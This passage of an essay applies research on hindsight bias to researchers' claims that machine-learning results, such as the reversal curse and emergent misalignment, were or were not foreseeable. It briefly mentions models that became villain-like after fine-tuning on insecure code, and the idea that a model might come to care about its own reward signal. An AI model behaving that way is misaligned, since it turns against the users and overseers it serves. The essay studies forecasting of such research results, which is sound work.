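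He also expressed the change as odds. The odds of a British victory rose from 33.8:66.2 to 57.2:42.8, a factor of 2.6. The average factor over the 24 comparisons was 1.96, and the factor was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. Knowing an outcome therefore roughly doubled its perceived odds, while its perceived probability rose on average from 25% to about 36%. A CIA (1999) chapter on intelligence analysis that retells the experiment mistakenly describes this as a rough doubling of perceived probability.

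Fischhoff then told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had, only slightly less than the earlier 10.8. He asked another 94 students to guess the answers of people who had not heard the ending, and those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. So people who know an outcome overestimate how well they would have foreseen it and how well others did.

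Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from those who knew no ending. Readers of the reversal-curse paper could choose among facts in a similar way, because one familiar theory explained failure and another would have explained success just as well.

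Fischhoff's average allows a rough correction. Suppose a reader says, after seeing the result, that they would have given the reversal curse a 70% chance. Dividing those odds (2.33) by his average of 1.96 gives odds of 1.19, or a 54% chance. The same correction lowers 95% only to about 91%. A bias of this size could lead someone who had been undecided to say "I thought so", but it couldn't lead someone who had confidently predicted the opposite to call the result "pretty obvious". The bias may well be larger for the paper's readers, who learned the result along with a page of charts and an explanation, than for Fischhoff's students, who read just one extra sentence.

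### Misremembering a forecast

Evans's recollections raise a slightly different problem, because he was reporting answers people had actually given. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Some time after the trips, they asked the students, without warning, to reproduce their original estimates. If students couldn't remember a number, they were to give the one they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

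For events that they thought had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. After two weeks, 67% of the students erred mainly in this direction, and after three to six months it was 84%. For events that they thought had not happened, 57% erred mainly towards lower probabilities, which chance could explain. A line fitted to the first set of answers has the equation

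$$\text{remembered probability} = 54 + 0.37 \times \text{original probability}$$

so a student who had given an event 20% would, if it happened, remember giving it about 61%. Few events that unlikely did happen, which makes the line least reliable at the low end, where surprises are.

According to the students, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But judged by the forecasts they remembered making, almost nothing they had thought unlikely happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who remember their forecasts this way have little reason to try to forecast better.

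Evans described his poll about *Connecting the Dots* two months after the paper's announcement, and his survey about emergent misalignment more than a year after that paper came out. After similar delays, most of Fischhoff and Beyth's students remembered giving the events that happened a higher probability than they actually had. Evans remembers that his respondents did not expect the results. If his memory has shifted in the same direction as the students', his respondents were even more doubtful than he recalls.

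It is unclear whether making a forecast beforehand protects people from hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth found about the same bias in 64 students who had not filled in the first questionnaire and were asked what they would have forecast. But the CIA chapter describes another of Fischhoff's experiments, in which some 320 people answered 75 factual questions. People exaggerated what they had known when they tried to reproduce an earlier answer after seeing the correct one, and exaggerated more when judging how they would have answered a question that was new to them. If that is right, readers who first learned of the reversal curse from the paper's title are less reliable about their own expectations than authors who had thought about the question before running the experiment.

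### How well these findings have held up

In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff examined the complaint that a study's results were "highly predictable" and so nobody needed to run it. Their participants read descriptions of experiments. Those told the result of a first trial expected further trials to repeat it more often than did those who had only imagined that result. The open-science group FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat this, under *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 (a different Chen from the one behind the forecasting benchmark). They found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 people.

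The same researchers repeated Fischhoff's experiment on ignoring the outcome, this time with 890 people, and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 66% of the time. For a difference of 0.40 the figure is 61%, and with no bias it would be 50%.

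FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists two failed replications, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). They may be one study counted twice, since both looked at depressive symptoms and describe their results in nearly the same words. The researchers tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference on their main comparison, but a small difference of 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled everything. Reviewing the field, Roese and Vohs (2012) put the literature at more than 800 papers and describe hindsight bias in people of different ages around the world. One or two failed replications don't overturn that evidence, but they are a reason to treat the 1975 figures as the high end.

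A bigger doubt is that most of these participants were students judging events they knew little about. The CIA chapter describes a small version of the experiment with intelligence analysts, who had made numerical estimates and later tried to recall them. It calls the results "not clear-cut" but suggests they leaned the same way. Machine-learning researchers could do better than students because they know more about the subject, or worse because their reputations depend on having predicted results correctly.

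### Whether to believe a claim of surprise

Hindsight should make authors understate their surprise. By the time they write the abstract, they have known the result for months and have probably found an explanation that makes it seem natural. Hindsight is therefore a reason to trust an author who still writes "to our surprise" more than a reader who says the result was obvious.

But authors gain from surprising results. Reviewers may reject a paper whose finding they consider obvious, and few people share a result that everyone expected. An author who was only mildly curious about a result therefore has good reasons to call it surprising, and can do so without lying because the word covers even slight surprise. Nobody has measured how strong either pressure was on these authors, so there is no good basis for assuming that the two cancel out.

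A reported surprise is weaker evidence of what researchers expected when it makes the paper look better. The mistaken expectation about coin frequencies in *Connecting the Dots* only made that experiment harder to interpret, so there was little reason to invent it. The same paper's abstract introduces the Paris result with "Remarkably", which may be just as sincere but did make the paper look better.

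People's actions at the time can also support their later accounts of what they believed. For example, Evans recalls being sceptical about the insecure-code model, and the team then trained comparison models, which fits with his account. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it isn't conclusive, because a careful team would have run the comparison anyway.

A report of surprise is also some evidence of earlier confidence. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz asked people how confident they were in their answers, told them whether they had been right, and then asked how surprised they were. Among correct answers, the more confident people had been, the less surprise they reported. Unlike Moore and Schatz, we have no earlier confidence ratings from Evans or Berglund, so we have to guess their confidence from the surprise they reported.

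Turner's claim of foresight is the one case in which a researcher's memory can be checked against his own published number. He remembered the 60% correctly but attached it to a broader claim than the one he had forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth couldn't have detected this kind of error, because they gave their students the same list of outcomes both times. Such errors may be common when a forecaster recalls, a year later, one sentence from a long post. They are even more likely with a recalled poll, because its wording was never written down.

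### "I would have predicted it"

One forum commenter called the emergent misalignment results "exactly the kind of thing I would have predicted 5 years ago". The commenter had long believed that current training methods make models generalize in many crazy ways, and that the only safe prediction is that we won't get what we want. For example, a model might come to care about its own reward signal or some strange moral principle.

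This claim is about a general outlook, so it is more believable than a claim to have foreseen a particular result, because people who have held a view for years usually leave some written trace of it. Hindsight bias, which Fischhoff measured, would still affect how well the result seems to fit the view.

The prediction that generalization will be unpredictable is a weaker claim than it seems. In an invented example, three people each assigned probabilities before the insecure-code experiment.

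| Outlook | Only the coding changes | The model becomes a general villain | Some other odd change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training has narrow effects | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Generalization is wild and unpredictable | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| Fine-tuning changes the character a model plays | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The model became something like a villain. That result favours the second outlook over the first by 4 to 1, so the commenter deserves some credit relative to people who expected nothing. But it favours the third outlook over the second by 10 to 1, because someone who thinks almost any strange thing could happen can't give much probability to each, and would have missed this one too. If the commenter had answered the survey from Evans's team in line with the second outlook, the answer would probably have counted among those that did not foresee the result.

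Another commenter made much the same objection. The misaligned models behaved like cartoon villains familiar from fiction, not in the alien or inscrutable way that people who talked about strange goals had suggested. A small amount of training on secure code also reversed the change surprisingly well. The first commenter thought this was the wrong lesson and that researchers should expect many other strange generalizations.

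That last expectation is almost sure to come true, largely regardless of whether the outlook is right. If each fine-tuning experiment has only a 2% chance of producing something strange, 200 experiments will produce at least one strange result about 98% of the time. A sharper version would be that nobody can predict which datasets have which effects more accurately than base rates would. The commenter didn't make that claim, and its strongest form already looks wrong, since Chen and colleagues' forecasting system slightly beat base rates.

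The CIA chapter suggests that analysts ask themselves whether they would have been surprised if the opposite had happened. Readers who found the reversal curse obvious would have to say that they would have been astonished if GPT-3 had correctly answered "Daphne Barrington". Some could say so honestly, and Nanda's reasoning implies that he would have been. The commenter who expected wild generalization would find it harder to claim surprise at the opposite result, because a model that learned to write insecure code and stayed polite would hardly have been astonishing.

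Knowing about hindsight bias gives little protection against it. The CIA chapter reports that researchers briefed one group of test subjects on the bias and told them to compensate for it, but the subjects couldn't. LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* explains the bias on the same forum where people debated the reversal curse, but reading it may not have protected them.

### Twenty possible results, two papers

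Even if researchers remembered their predictions perfectly, selection would still affect which results people hear about. Suppose a well-calibrated panel of forecasters gives each of twenty fine-tuning experiments a 10% chance of producing some strange effect. About two of the effects appear. The teams that find an effect publish it as a surprise, and the others move on to other work.

A reader who scores the panel on the two published results gives it a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Over all twenty experiments, the panel's score is

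$$\frac{2 \times 0.81 + 18 \times 0.01}{20} = 0.09$$

and nobody could expect to do better on events that really do have a 10% chance.

The real situation is probably somewhere in between, with some of the uneventful results reaching print. If a share $s$ of them does, the score on the published results is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.81 + 18s \times 0.01}{2 + 18s}$$

| Share of uneventful results published | The panel's apparent Brier score |
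|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.16 |
| All | 0.09 |

Even if teams published a quarter of their uneventful results, excellent forecasters would look no better than people who answer 50% to everything. A reader therefore needs to know how many experiments were run before judging the panel. Calibrated forecasters should expect two strange effects in twenty experiments and would see five or more only about 4% of the time, so five or more would be a reason to doubt the panel.

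The example closely fits the survey about emergent misalignment. The team surveyed researchers about a result that had already astonished the team, and there is no sign that it surveyed anyone about experiments with unremarkable results. If it had asked the same researchers about twenty of its datasets, they might have been right about eighteen by predicting "nothing much" every time. They would still have missed this result, but nobody would conclude from the survey that researchers are bad at forecasting generalization.

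Some studies do report results for the full set of cases they tested, not only the striking ones. On Chen and colleagues' test questions, a prediction of "nothing much" would have been right about 78% of the time. Ye and colleagues also report results over a whole set of datasets, but they chose those datasets for their hidden side effects, so selection still affects which cases were tested.

Uneventful results also appear in papers whose main result was positive. Binder and colleagues listed the self-prediction tasks on which their models failed, and the researchers who trained a model to forecast its own generalization reported that they couldn't reproduce any effect that would baffle a person. Papers that report only uneventful results are much rarer. One reason is that a null result is hard to interpret. Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiment worked only after they paraphrased the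 training data. A team that had stopped before then would have had a null result caused mostly by its training data, and would have been sensible not to publish it.

### A failed expectation in print

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports in its abstract that the author's hypothesis was wrong. Terry fine-tuned one copy of an open model with 32 billion weights on 98 short exchanges in which a user asks for its favourite sports team and it names a team from a coastal American state. A second copy was trained on 99 exchanges that named Southern teams. Terry then asked both copies and the original model to rate their support for things like gay marriage, immigration and each political party from 0 to 9.

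Terry expected, based on earlier work on out-of-context generalization, that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Instead, the two copies gave similar answers on most questions, with no clear lean. Both answered more in favor of gun rights and abortion than the original did. The original was almost certain to give gay marriage a 9, while both copies sometimes gave it a 1.

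The expectation was reasonable, and it also follows from the argument about characters that makes emergent misalignment look foreseeable. A fan of Clemson football is more likely than average to be Southern, and Southerners are more likely than average to be conservative. The experiment was small, with one model and one training run for each dataset, but it is a case where the argument had to be applied before anyone knew the result, and it led to the wrong prediction.

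Terry suggests that the copies may mainly have learned to voice opinions, since the original usually denied having any. Some of the spread may also be incoherence. When asked to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, the coastal copy answered with something about "taco ingredient selection". A third copy, trained for example on favourite colours, would have helped separate the effect of sport from the effect of having favourites.

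The paper is better evidence of prior expectations than a statement of surprise, but weaker evidence than an advance forecast. Terry describes the nine questions, but not the hypothesis, as pre-registered, and links to no registry entry. The hypothesis gives a direction but no date or probability, so it can't have a Brier score. Terry also had more to report than the failure, because the training did change the model's politics. If the answers had stayed the same, this would have been one of the eighteen uneventful experiments and might not have been published.

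### What each case can support

The remarks about the reversal curse support the modest claim that informed people found both success and failure believable. Several readers said they would have expected success, even though hindsight would have pushed them towards saying the opposite. Several others called the failure obvious, which hindsight would have encouraged. The case that the failure was surprising is therefore somewhat stronger than a count of comments suggests, but the remarks don't show what most researchers would have said in August 2023.

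Evans's poll about hidden structure supports a slightly stronger conclusion. If he remembers it correctly, at least a few alignment researchers thought that models would fail at most of what he described. Neither the usual drift of memory nor the editing of the transcript would undermine that. The poll can't show that success seemed very unlikely, because nobody recorded how confident the doubters were.

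His own expectation about base GPT-4 is retrospective evidence about one well-informed person. Casper's ten probabilities also come from one person, but he wrote them down, so others can check how good his judgment was. They concern one company's paper and are weak evidence of how hard generalization is to foresee. The maze questionnaire is more useful for this subject because it shows that about seven people with the same description of a network could disagree by 80 percentage points about what it had learned. Most of that disagreement arose before the answer could have influenced anyone.

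The results of Ye and colleagues support a claim about a rate only for datasets chosen to mislead readers. On ordinary datasets, a reader who expects nothing unusual will usually be right.

The emergent misalignment survey is the best evidence that researchers failed to foresee one of the well-known results. The similar account in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* adds little to Evans's, since it may be based on what the team told others. The survey doesn't show that the result was unforeseeable, because respondents may have had ten minutes and a one-paragraph description. Unlike the other recollections, the survey could become better evidence if the team published the questionnaire and replies, which it presumably has. These would supply the missing numbers and wording and show whether anyone came close to predicting the result.
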